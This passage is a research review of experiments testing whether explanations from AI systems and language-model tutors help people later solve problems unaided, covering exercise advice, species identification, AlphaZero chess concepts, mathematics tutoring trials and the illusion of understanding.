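Many users want a recommendation, so withholding it isn't always practical. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) kept the recommendation and explained why the AI's choice was better than the one a person would probably have made. Most systems instead list every reason for their choice, including reasons the reader would have thought of herself.

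The participants chose exercises for fictional people. Natalie, for example, is 62, retired and not very active. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and she likes indoor and group activities. The AI says that many people would choose resistance training for her but recommends pilates, because it does much more for flexibility.

To produce this explanation, the system first scores how well each exercise suits Natalie:

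score = w · g(x, y)

Here x describes Natalie, y describes an exercise, and g lists how well the two match in intensity, goals and preferences. The weights w determine how much each match counts. Buçinca and colleagues estimated one set of weights, wₑ, from an exercise expert's rankings and another, wₕ, from the choices ordinary people made without AI. The recommendation is the exercise that scores highest under wₑ. The likely human answer is the one that scores highest under wₕ among the remaining exercises.

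The system then compares the two exercises item by item, using the expert's weights:

difference = wₑ ∘ g(x, recommendation) − wₑ ∘ g(x, likely human answer)

The symbol ∘ means multiplying each match by its own weight without adding up the results. Suppose pilates gets 1 point for building muscle and 3 for flexibility, while resistance training gets 2 and 0. The differences are −1 and +3, so the explanation is mostly about flexibility, but it also includes the fact that resistance training builds more muscle. It leaves out anything on which the exercises tie, such as being indoors. Finally, GPT-4 turns the result into prose and adds any facts the reader needs, such as that pilates lengthens muscles.

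In the experiment, people chose exercises for five characters without help, then for 14 with help, and finally for five new ones without help. The AI was right about 71% of the time. When it was wrong, it recommended the exercise people were likely to choose and compared it with an even less suitable one. The analysis included 628 people in five groups. The table shows their scores on the final unassisted test, adjusted for how they did at the start.

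| What people received | Unassisted score | Effect size compared with no AI (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | |
| Recommendation with all the reasons for it | 39% | 0.30 (0.03 to 0.57) |
| Comparison with a random alternative | 41% | 0.40 (0.13 to 0.67) |
| Comparison with the person's own answer, given first | 43% | 0.47 (0.19 to 0.74) |
| Comparison with the predicted human answer | 47% | 0.65 (0.37 to 0.94) |

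After correcting for multiple comparisons, all three groups with contrastive explanations did significantly better than the group without AI, but the group with ordinary explanations did not. Explanations using the predicted answer also led to higher scores than ordinary ones, with an effect size of 0.35 (0.11 to 0.60), a gain of less than half a question on a five-question test.

Neither assisted performance nor ratings would have revealed this advantage. While they had the AI's help, people given ordinary explanations got 58% right and people given the predicted comparison got 56%, a difference that chance could easily produce. Among people who had AI help, those who felt more competent had not learned more.

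It is less clear that the benefit came from predicting the reader's answer. The best comparison is with the group that saw a random alternative, because its explanations had the same format. People who saw the predicted answer scored 6 points higher than that group (effect size 0.26), but the difference was only marginally significant after correction (p = 0.09). Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the difference was small because even a random exercise was often a sensible option. People whose own answers the AI addressed did no better than people who saw a predicted one, which fits their theory less well. If the benefit comes from correcting the reader's actual mistake, the first group should have learned the most. However, its members received an ordinary explanation whenever they had already agreed with the AI.

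The comparisons with the no-AI group may also overstate how much the AI helped. The team recruited 800 people and excluded some for answering too quickly or too slowly. In the AI groups only, it also excluded people who scored below 20% or kept choosing the same exercise. The comparisons among the AI groups are safer because those groups all had the same exclusion rules.

No group received the recommendation without an explanation, so some of the learning may have come from seeing which exercises the AI picked. There was also no delayed test, and a benefit in the first session may not last. Trattner describes a study by Rani and colleagues in which conversations with an AI improved people's judgments of claims at the time, but their unaided accuracy on new claims fell over four weeks. That study had no comparison group, so the AI may not have caused the decline.

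### Recognising bees, butterflies and eye disease

In *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?*, Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann (2024) asked 1,200 people to tell apart three similar species of wild bee, which differ mainly in the colour and fuzziness of two parts of the body. Everyone identified the bees in ten photographs alone, ten with an AI's help and ten more alone. Some people received only the AI's answer, without an explanation.

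The study had six groups of 200 people. One saw only the AI's answer, and another also saw how confident the AI was. Two groups saw small image patches marked green or red to show which visual features had mattered, and the last two saw three similar photographs that the AI had classified the same way. All six groups did better with the AI than without it, but explanations didn't noticeably add to the improvement. Once the AI was taken away, every group was about as accurate as it had been at the start.

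This is a discouraging result from a large study, but it doesn't prove that the explanations taught nothing. People may have been tired by the last ten photographs, which could have hidden some learning, and the study had no group that never received AI help to show how much scores fell from tiredness alone. Chiaburu and colleagues also didn't report an equivalence test. Participants were paid only six cents for each set of tasks, so many may have had little reason to study the explanations. The AI also made mistakes, which people who saw similar photographs were especially likely to accept, so some of the lessons were wrong.

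Earlier research had more success with a program designed to teach. In *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations*, Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues (2018) taught people to recognise five species of butterfly, three kinds of retinal scan (one healthy and two diseased) or three handwritten Chinese characters. Learners guessed what each of 20 images showed and then saw the right answer. Some also saw highlights on the parts of the image that identified it, such as the white spots on a Queen butterfly's wings. Everyone then classified 20 new images without feedback.

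In some groups, a program also chose which images to teach with. It simulates a learner who keeps a rule until it gives a wrong answer, then switches to another, favouring rules that fit the images seen so far. The simplest version picks the images that should reduce this learner's errors the most. The full version also favours typical images and images whose highlights are concentrated in a small area. The table shows the percentage of new images that people classified correctly, with about 40 people per group.

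| | Random images, answers only | Random images, with highlights | Chosen images, answers only | Chosen images, with highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butterflies | 65% | 67% | 65% | 68% |
| Retinal scans | 51% | 63% | 65% | 72% |
| Chinese characters | 47% | 59% | 52% | 46% |

The first two columns give the fairest estimate of what the highlights added, because both groups saw randomly selected images. The transfer effect was about 12 points for retinal scans and for Chinese characters, but only 2 for butterflies, where many learners still confused the three similar species. Retinal scans have similar layouts, so the highlights could show the signs of disease clearly, while the butterflies appeared in many different poses and surroundings.

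The 46% in the last column reflects a failure of the program, though the highlights may also have contributed. The fourth character it chose was an unusual example that most learners got wrong, and this may have misled them about the whole category. Mac Aodha and colleagues then asked people to sort the characters by appearance and used their judgments, along with hand-made ratings of the highlights, to choose a new set of images, and the score rose to 65%. The simulated learner's measure of similarity between characters had probably been too different from a person's.

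Three things might explain why highlights taught people more here than explanations did in the bee study. These learners had to guess before seeing each answer, the answers were always correct, and the program was designed only to teach. The feedback condition in the nutrition experiments shared the first two features, and people learned there too. This suggests that advisers would teach more if they could sometimes let people answer first and then tell them with certainty whether they were right. A doctor's adviser could do this with past patients whose diagnoses are known, but usually not with a current patient.

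### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

In all of these studies, an expert could have taught people the same things. But AI systems that outperform every human might contain knowledge that no teacher has. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract such knowledge from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, and teach it to four grandmasters.

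They looked for concepts in the numbers that AlphaZero's neural network computes for each position. AlphaZero considers many possible continuations of a game and picks the best one it finds. If z⁺ₜ stands for the network's numbers at step t of that continuation and z⁻ₜ for those at the same step of a worse one, a concept is a list of weights v for which

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

The vector v measures something that is at least as strong in the better line of play throughout. For plans that prevent something, the inequality is reversed. Many lists of weights meet this condition, so the method searches for one with few nonzero weights, which keeps out irrelevant detail.

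To find which of these candidates could be taught, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated each concept, then tested it on positions it hadn't seen. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers then removed 27.1% of the remainder, which were not clearly more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

The four grandmasters had all held world championship titles. Each one tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The solutions were what education researchers call worked examples, but they contained only moves, with no explanation in words or even a name for the concept.

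| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. In one puzzle, a grandmaster chose a natural developing move with the bishop. AlphaZero first uses the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakens the opponent's king, then retreats the bishop to the square the grandmaster had chosen. That weakness later makes a queen sacrifice worthwhile. After studying this concept, the grandmaster solved two of four new puzzles, compared with none of the first four.

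A grandmaster's solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's, so the test measured both how well grandmasters could predict AlphaZero and how well they could find good moves. These skills are nearly the same here, because AlphaZero plays so much better than people that predicting its move usually means finding a good one.

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But given that mix of rises and falls, the usual standard error across concepts would be at least 0.3, so the average gain is less certain than they report.

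The bigger problem is that the study had no comparison group. The second set of puzzles might have been easier, although the researchers assigned puzzles to the two sets at random. The grandmasters might also have just learned to look for strange moves, which would help with any puzzle taken from AlphaZero's games. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think that players of this standard already look for such moves. They could have tested it by having some grandmasters study random positions from AlphaZero's games. They made this comparison with the weaker version of AlphaZero, which improved much more when it studied examples of a concept than when it studied random positions. Because the grandmasters had little time, the researchers chose to test more concepts instead. They describe the result as a proof of concept, which seems right.

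Mathematicians are now in a similar position to the grandmasters, since AI systems have produced proofs that experts struggle to follow. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), an essay on one of these results, reports that the first readers had to decipher the write-ups. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares how AI and human proofs of results in Euclid's *Elements* are built, but it doesn't examine what readers learn from them. No one appears to have tested which ideas mathematicians can take from the 2026 AI proofs and reuse on their own problems.

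### Models that set out to teach

Unlike AlphaZero, a language model can answer a grandmaster's questions and notice what they have misunderstood. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that models should actively help people understand them, over a long conversation and while keeping track of what each person knows. This goes further than the exercise adviser, which used a single prediction of what an average person would choose.

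In one hypothetical example from Kim and colleagues, a conversational chess system determines that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. It then creates puzzles slightly beyond what she can do alone, and she asks about whatever confuses her. Kim and colleagues suggest testing whether she has learned a concept by showing her new positions and asking her to predict how the system would classify them. Where nobody can check the concept directly, researchers could see whether her chess rating rises.

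Kim and colleagues point out that this kind of teaching is hard to evaluate because the learner's replies are part of the method being tested, a problem they call "human-entangled-in-the-loop". Two players who begin with the same system and concept may ask different questions and so receive different lessons. Another researcher can't exactly repeat a lesson that depended on what one player said. If a player who asks many questions learns a lot, it is hard to know how much of that learning is due to the system.

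Random assignment solves part of this problem. Researchers could randomly assign half the players to talk with the system and the other half to study annotated games for the same length of time, then test everyone on new positions without help. The difference in scores would be a valid estimate of the conversations' average effect compared with studying the games, even if no two conversations were alike. As with the adaptive geometry tutor, though, the result would apply to the whole system, not to any single explanation.

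A third group could read transcripts of other players' conversations. If they learned less, it would suggest that taking part matters, though they would be missing both explanations fitted to their own misunderstandings and the effort of replying. A fourth group would be needed to separate those two effects. Its members would reply to a system that ignores their replies when it chooses the next explanation.

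Kim and colleagues also warn that a conversation may leave out important parts of a model's behaviour, and that models often can't identify why they do well or badly. They consider the approach unsuitable for high-stakes safety work with models that might deceive people. Their paper is a proposal and includes no trial of whether people learn more this way.

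## Can people solve new problems alone after a language model has taught them?

Language models tutor millions of students, but researchers rarely check what those students can later do without them. In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) graded 88 papers on conversational language-model tutors. Each grade is the strongest claim about learners that the paper supports.

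| Level | What the paper establishes | Papers that go no higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Part of a tutor works, such as a program that infers from a conversation what a student knows | 12 |
| 2 | The tutor's replies are good teaching by some standard, such as giving a hint instead of the answer | 49 |
| 3 | The tutor affects what happens next, such as whether a student gets the next step right | 17 |
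| 4 | Real learners have learned something | 9 |
| 5 | The learning transfers to new material or lasts beyond a delay | 1 |

Ten papers measured human learning, and only one of them measured transfer or delayed retention. Many of the other 78 weren't designed to measure learning. A paper about simulating students, for instance, may not need to test real ones. But even among the 34 papers that reported some outcome for the learner or the task, only ten measured learning. The levels rank claims, not the quality of the research, so a careful paper at level 2 may be better work than a weak one at level 4.

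Level 5 combines remembering a practised method with solving unfamiliar problems, but someone can still remember a method after a week and not know how to approach an unfamiliar problem. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026), the only paper to reach this level, tested pupils a week after practice on the same type of question, which is near transfer after a delay. By this grading, none of the 88 papers established far transfer.

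### Explanations compared with bare answers

*Math Education with Large Language Models* (Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023), which the audit leaves out, gives the cleanest comparison between having a language model's explanation and not having it. In its trial, people practised high-school mathematics problems with various kinds of help, then tried to solve new but similar problems with none.

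In their first experiment, Kumar and colleagues randomly assigned about 1,200 participants to see either only the correct answer to each practice problem or the answer with an explanation by GPT-4. They also randomly varied whether people had to attempt the problem before seeing this help or saw the help first. The experiment therefore compared the explanations with the answer alone, as in the invented screening trial.

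Jake Hofman, one of the researchers, said in a talk that GPT-4 with no special instructions explained one of the problems with a correct but rather obscure formula. When the researchers told it to act like a human tutor, it suggested choosing a value for a number that the problem had left unspecified. For example, to find out what happens to a price that rises by 20% and then falls by 20%, someone can start from 100, go up to 120 and down to 96, and see that the price has fallen by 4%.

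People who saw explanations did better on the test than people who saw only answers. The benefit was largest for those who had tried the problem first, but those who read the explanation before trying also benefited. The tutor-like explanations may have been slightly better than the plain ones, but the evidence was weak.

Extra reading time probably doesn't explain all of this, because Kumar and colleagues found that people used the strategies from the explanations on the test problems. People who saw explanations also felt they had learned more and found the test easier. Unlike in the exercise experiment, people's impressions moved in the same direction as their scores.

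In a second experiment, some explanations contained arithmetic errors and ended in a wrong answer. Kumar and colleagues found that people learned less from these than from correct explanations, but more than from seeing only the correct answer.

This can happen because an explanation with a wrong sum can still teach the right method. An explanation of the screening problem might say that 99 of the 990 healthy people test positive, when the right number is about 89, and conclude that a positive result means about an 8% chance of disease. A reader who followed its method would still get the next problem right. If the explanation instead divided the nine ill people who test positive by all 1,000 people, a reader who copied the method would get every later problem wrong. The researchers claim only that certain types of error may do less harm than people had thought. The medical trainees who picked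 up a biased adviser's mistakes had learned something closer to a wrong method.

The test used problems similar to the practice ones and followed the practice phase without a delay of days or weeks. The results therefore show that an explanation from a language model can teach a method well enough for people to use it on similar problems soon afterwards. Choosing a convenient number would also help with many problems that look nothing like the practised ones, but the experiment didn't test whether people would think to do it there.

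### A tutor that asks questions

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial of an AI tutor that works mainly by asking questions. The tutor was LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, and Eedi is an online mathematics platform. The trial ran for seven weeks with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five British secondary schools.

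Pupils worked through short units, each on one topic. If a pupil got the first question of a unit wrong, they received help. The researchers had assigned 91 pupils to receive a hint written in advance for the wrong answer they chose, and the other 74 to chat with a tutor. For each chat, the platform decided at random whether a human tutor would write the messages alone or supervise LearnLM. LearnLM received the pupil's wrong answer and the misconception behind it, with instructions to help the pupil find the mistake without revealing the answer.

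After getting help, pupils tried the same question again. Later they reached the next unit, which built on the last one but covered a new topic. They answered its first question alone, because help appeared only after a mistake. The table shows how often pupils succeeded, adjusted for their earlier performance.

| Help received | Same question again | First question of the next unit (95% credible interval) |
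|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% (54.2% to 58.2%) |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% (55.8% to 65.4%) |
| LearnLM, supervised by a human tutor | 93.0% | 66.2% (61.1% to 71.2%) |

Either kind of tutoring beat the hint by more than 25 points on the repeated question but by only 4.5 to 10 points on the next topic, so most of the advantage didn't carry over.

The difference that attracted attention, 66.2% against 60.7%, is 5.5 points, with an interval from −1.4 to +12.4. The LearnLM Team put the probability that supervised LearnLM was better at 93.6%. That is encouraging but not conclusive by the usual standard, because the interval includes zero. The advantage over hints looks more secure, although the interval for the hint group may be too narrow. It is about as wide as 2,400 independent answers would give, but the answers came from 91 pupils, so it probably leaves out some of the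 chance variation between pupils.

A human tutor also read every message before the pupil saw it. The tutors approved 76.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts with no changes or with changes of one or two characters, such as deleting an emoji. A later review found five factual errors and nothing harmful. The tutors intervened on the rest, most often to change the pace, because pupils who already had the answer grew tired of further questions. LearnLM on its own might have lost some of those pupils' interest. So the trial compares a teacher who has an AI system's drafts with a teacher who doesn't, and it doesn't measure how well the model teaches unsupervised.

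Because the platform chose the type of tutor separately for each chat, the same pupil could have LearnLM on one topic and a human on the next. This makes the comparison efficient, since differences in ability between pupils largely cancel out. However, it also means the study can't show the effect of a term with one kind of tutor. Some tutors also said they had learned new ways of questioning from the drafts. If they used these when teaching alone, the measured difference would be smaller than the real one.

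### A test one week later

Oreopoulos and colleagues studied an AI tutor that worked without a human supervisor, and they tested pupils a week later. More than 6,000 pupils aged roughly 11 to 14 in Hamilton County, Tennessee, spent one class period on a practice platform with videos, problems and immediate feedback. Half of them, chosen at random, also had the AI tutor, which gave hints for the first step of a problem by offering two options to choose from. When pupils made a mistake, the tutor led them through the problem, while pupils without the tutor saw a written solution.

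This is a demanding comparison because pupils without the tutor had the same lesson, problems and class period, and could also study worked solutions. Research suggests that worked solutions are often effective by themselves.

The researchers also varied when pupils could move on. Some had to answer three questions in a row correctly first, while others could move on sooner. The idea was that a pupil who must solve the next question alone has a reason to understand the help on the current one.

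Among pupils without the AI tutor, the rule raised the share who got three correct answers in a row on the first practice exercise by 28.7 percentage points. It had no clear effect on the test a week later. A run of correct answers can come from lucky guesses or familiarity with the questions, so it is a poor substitute for a delayed test.

The AI tutor slowed pupils down and they completed fewer questions, but after a mistake they were more likely to get the next attempt right. A week later, on the question that matched the first exercise, pupils who had both the tutor and the rule did about 3 percentage points better than pupils who had only the rule. The two groups did essentially the same on the corresponding question from a topic they hadn't practised. Without the rule, the tutor made almost no difference to scores a week later.

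The three-point gain is small, but pupils with neither the tutor nor the rule were only about 4 points more likely to get that kind of question right if they had practised it. The greater worry is that chance could have produced the gain, because it was only marginally significant and appeared in one of two exercises under one of two rules. Oreopoulos seems to agree, as FutureEd quotes him saying that there are "at least some hints" of value compared with no AI.

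### When help during practice lowers later scores

In other trials, people did better with a language model and then worse without it. Oreopoulos and colleagues describe a trial by Bastani and colleagues as the closest to their own. It randomly assigned nearly a thousand high-school students to practise mathematics without AI, with an ordinary GPT-4 chat window, or with a version of GPT-4 whose instructions were meant to protect learning.

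Practice scores rose by 48% with the ordinary chat and by 127% with the protective version. In the later exam, taken without AI, students who had used the ordinary chat scored 17% lower than students who had never had access. These are relative changes, so if a student without access scored 60 out of 100, a student who had used the chat would score about 50. The protective version largely removed this harm but didn't clearly improve exam scores compared with practising without AI.

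In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in adults after only 10 to 15 minutes. In their first experiment, people solved 12 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. Half of the people had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with each problem and its solution, so they could get the answer by typing "answer?". Then the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone tried three more problems. People could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers. In both groups, anyone who gave a wrong answer saw the correct solution.

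Without the sidebar, the AI group solved 57% of the test problems, compared with 74% for people who had never had AI. This gap overstates the effect because the researchers had dropped everyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, and people with GPT-5 could reach three by copying. The rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the comparison group but only six of the 191 in the AI group, so more of the weaker participants stayed in the AI group.

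Liu and colleagues recognised the problem and repeated the experiment with a short pretest, which excluded about 12% of each group. Among the 585 people analysed, the AI group got 71% right and the comparison group 77%. The gap had shrunk from 17 points to 6 but was still statistically significant. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the AI group got 76% right and the comparison group 89%.

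The evidence for the title's other claim, that people give up more easily, is less consistent than the evidence on scores. In the reading experiment, people who had used AI skipped 8% of the test questions, compared with 1% for the others. In the better of the two fraction experiments, the figures were 10% and 7%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Skipped problems affect any transfer test because they count as unsolved even if the person could have solved them. If we leave out skipped questions, the AI group in the reading experiment got about 83% right and the comparison group about 90%, so roughly half of the 13-point gap remains. This is only a rough correction, since people presumably skip the questions they find hardest. Researchers who want to measure learning should report skipped questions separately and give people a reason to try.

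### Learning a new tool at work

Programmers who have an AI system write their code may regret forgetting how to write it themselves if they later have to find its errors. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied this with 52 experienced Python users. They were asked to complete two tasks with Trio, a library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. Half had a chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

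The assistant didn't make people significantly faster. People who had used it scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 on the quiz than people who hadn't, an effect size of 0.74. That is about 15 percentage points, although the paper gives the difference as 17%. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. The group without AI scored higher even though four of its 26 members ran out of time before finishing the second task.

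From screen recordings, the researchers sorted people in the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it check or fix their code | 4 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% |
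| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |

These results are weak evidence that asking for explanations protects learning, because the groups are tiny and people chose for themselves how to use the assistant. Those who asked what a piece of code does may have been more curious or more able programmers to begin with. The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI. Even if their way of working caused their scores, it seems only to have kept them from scoring lower than people without AI.

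Participants were told to finish as fast as they could and received a flat fee, which may have increased the loss. Many people face similar pressure at work, though a course normally wouldn't impose it. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with AI agents that write code on their own, because people don't have to work out what to ask.

Their pilot studies also show how hard it is to keep a comparison group free of AI. In the first pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. Stricter warnings reduced this only to about 25%. The researchers then moved to a different recruitment service and checked screen recordings.

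### What separates the good results from the bad ones

These trials disagree partly because they compared different things. Kumar and colleagues compared explanations with bare answers, whereas the trials by Bastani, Shen and Liu and their colleagues compared access to AI with doing the same work unaided. People could therefore learn more from an explanation than from a bare answer, but less than they would from an hour of practice.

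Differences between the comparison groups can't fully explain why the results differ, though, because those groups are sometimes similar. In one of Kumar and colleagues' groups, people tried a problem, found out whether they were right, and saw the correct answer if they were wrong. People in Liu and colleagues' comparison group did much the same. Adding a language model to this routine helped in Kumar and colleagues' study but hurt in Liu and colleagues' study.

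The results most likely differ because only some trials let people use the help to avoid the problem. Kumar and colleagues made everybody attempt each practice problem, either before or after the help appeared. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, people could copy GPT-5's answers without solving any fraction problems themselves. The other trials fit this explanation. LearnLM was instructed not to reveal the answer, and the Tennessee tutor helped only when pupils had to solve the next problem themselves. Gajos and Mamykina's participants learned from an adviser's explanation when they still had to work out which meal to choose.

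There is some further evidence in what Liu and colleagues' participants said about how they had used GPT-5 in the second experiment.

| Group | People | Test problems solved | Test problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI mainly for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| Used AI for hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Had AI but didn't use it | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Never had AI | 277 | 77% | 7% |

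The people who asked for answers did worst, and those who asked for hints did about as well as people without AI. But the way people used the assistant may not have caused these differences. People who ignored it (third row) practised in nearly the same way as people who never had one, yet they scored 12 points higher. They were probably better at fractions from the start, in which case the people who asked for answers were probably worse at fractions from the start. The groups did not differ significantly on the pretest, but it consisted of three easy problems and would have missed a moderate difference. Oreopoulos and colleagues mention that Lehmann and colleagues found a similar correlation in programming classes, where students who asked for explanations learned more than students who asked for solutions.

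Settling the question requires assigning the type of help at random, as Bastani and colleagues did. Their protective tutor led to better exam results than the open chat. Kumar and colleagues randomised the timing of the help, and people did better when they attempted the problem first. Both results favour making people do some of the work themselves. Neither study shows much about the effect of the explanation's wording, which was only one of several differences between Bastani's two tutors.

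Where the comparison group practised without AI, people who got the careful forms of AI help mostly did about as well as that group. This was true of students who used Bastani's protective tutor, people who asked GPT-5 for hints, and programmers who asked for explanations. The exception is the small gain in Tennessee. Good design seems able to prevent the harm, but there is still little evidence that people learn more from a language model than from spending the same time practising.

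### Trials of whole products

Larger trials can help schools decide whether to buy a product. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied Khanmigo, the AI tutor on the practice website Khan Academy. According to LA School Report, they randomly assigned pupils in 18 Tennessee middle schools to use it for mathematics practice over two school years. The pupils' gains were similar to those from Khan Academy practice without AI.

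This is weak evidence about Khanmigo's explanations, because pupils saw few of them. Nearly all pupils tried the tutor, but the median pupil messaged it on only a third of the days they practised and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on a suggested prompt. LA School Report describes another AI tutoring programme in which pupils averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, although they were supposed to complete two 30-minute sessions.

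A trial can miss the benefit of a tutor's good explanations if pupils rarely use the tutor. Suppose that talking to the tutor after a mistake raised a pupil's chance of solving the next such problem alone by 10 percentage points. If pupils did this in 17% of the sessions where it could help, the average gain across those sessions would be 1.7 points, which is too small for most trials to detect. A tutor with worse explanations but a more prominent button could easily show a larger average gain.

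People might also credit an AI tutor's explanations for higher exam scores that had another cause. Adak and colleagues describe a five-month trial by Chung and colleagues in which high-school students had a language-model tutor and a program that chose their next practice problem. Students whose problems adapted to their progress did better on an unassisted final exam than students who had a fixed sequence. The product did raise exam scores, but the gain came from the order of the problems.

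To solve this, researchers could randomly vary the explanation that appears after a mistake and keep the rest of the product the same for everyone. Looking only at the pupils who used a tutor a lot wouldn't solve it, since those pupils may be more motivated than the rest. A school would still want the trial of the whole product, because an explanation doesn't help if pupils never open it.

The table compares the trials that tested people without help. Most tested them soon after practice, on the same kind of problem, so the harms observed could fade or grow with time.

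| Trial | Comparator | Delay before the test | Transfer distance | Result without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues, correct explanations | Correct answer alone | None reported | Near | Better with explanations, most of all after a first attempt |
| Kumar and colleagues, faulty explanations | Correct answer alone | None reported | Near | Better than the answer alone, worse than correct explanations |
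| LearnLM Team | Human tutor alone, or a written hint | Until the next unit | Next topic, building on the last | 66.2%, against 60.7% with a tutor and 56.2% with a hint |
| Oreopoulos and colleagues | Same platform with written solutions | About a week | Near | About 3 points better on one exercise, with the three-in-a-row rule |
| Bastani and colleagues, open chat | Practice without AI | Exam after access ended | Same mathematics course | 17% lower |
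| Bastani and colleagues, protective tutor | Practice without AI | Exam after access ended | Same mathematics course | No clear difference |
| Liu and colleagues, fractions with a pretest | Practice without AI | None | Near | 71% against 77% |
| Liu and colleagues, reading | Practice without AI | None | Near | 76% against 89% |
| Shen and Tamkin | Same tasks without AI | None | Quiz on the concepts used in the tasks | About 15 points lower |

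## How can understanding be told apart from persuasion?

Suppose an AI system answers the original screening problem by writing that a positive result means about a 9% chance of disease, because 9% of healthy people get a false alarm. This reasoning is wrong and gives the right answer only because the two figures happen to match. A reader could still agree with the answer, feel sure of it and rate the explanation highly. If she used the same reasoning on the next problem, where 5% of healthy people get a false alarm, she would answer 5% when the right answer is about 25%.

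An explanation can persuade people without teaching them how to solve similar problems. If it only persuades, they accept the AI's answers more often, whether those answers are right or wrong. If it improves their judgment, they accept right answers more often, wrong answers less often, or both. Researchers can't tell these effects apart in a study where the AI is always right, because better judgment would also make people agree with it more often.

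### The feeling of understanding

People often misjudge whether they have understood something, so asking them is an unreliable test. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes an experiment by Rozenblit and Keil in which participants rated how well they understood how 48 things work, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Across several versions of the experiment, people rated their understanding lower after writing explanations than before. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth. It was greater for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

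People's ratings of their own understanding can also fall when they haven't found a gap in what they're rating. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* reports that people who tried to explain how a zip works then said they knew less about how snow forms. Asking readers to explain an AI's reasoning before they rate their understanding of it might therefore lower all their ratings without showing which explanation taught them less. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that the illusion may arise partly because people believe they know whatever they could easily look up or ask an AI.

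People can even feel they learned more from the less effective of two lessons. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) had physics students attend both an active class and a lecture. The students learned more in the active class but thought they had learned more in the lecture. In a later summary, *Are students learning as much as they think they are?*, Deslauriers and McCarty (2020) write that a smooth lecturer can make people feel they are learning a lot even if they only listen and take notes. A fluent AI explanation could easily have the same effect.

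The feeling of learning isn't always misleading in this direction. *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* found that students felt they had learned more in the active session. The researchers suggest that medical students may judge their own learning better because they are further along in their education, or that the subject matter made the difference. These results suggest that the error isn't the same for everyone, so researchers couldn't apply a single correction for it.

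Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the illusion of explanatory depth in people reading AI explanations. Participants, most of whom had no practical knowledge of AI, saw 16 loan applications, each with an AI's estimate of the applicant's risk of missing a payment. Coloured shading showed how much each fact about the applicant had raised or lowered the estimate. The shading came from Shapley values, a kind of feature attribution that divides a prediction among the facts used to make it.

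The 107 people in the online study first saw the estimates without shading and rated their understanding at 4.33 out of 7 on average. With the shading, this rose to 4.75. They then wrote down how they thought the AI worked and answered eight questions that required predicting what it would do. They got 2.66 right on average, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. Their ratings stayed at about 4.6 through both tasks and fell to 3.64 only when they saw their results. In a second study, 40 people worked with a moderator present. They spent more time on the tasks and lowered their ratings as soon as they had written their explanations, from 4.60 to 3.95.

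Nobody took the test before seeing the shading, so the study doesn't show whether the explanations taught people anything. The final drop in ratings may also partly reflect disappointment. But a rating of 4 was supposed to mean that a person understood the relative importance of each fact, and people who understood that should have beaten guessing by more than one question in eight. Strikingly, taking the test didn't make the online participants doubt themselves.

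*Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) reports a similar mismatch in preliminary results. People thought a model whose workings they could see was easier to understand than one explained with Shapley values, but they did better on a test of understanding when given Shapley values. They also overestimated how well these values would help them generalise.

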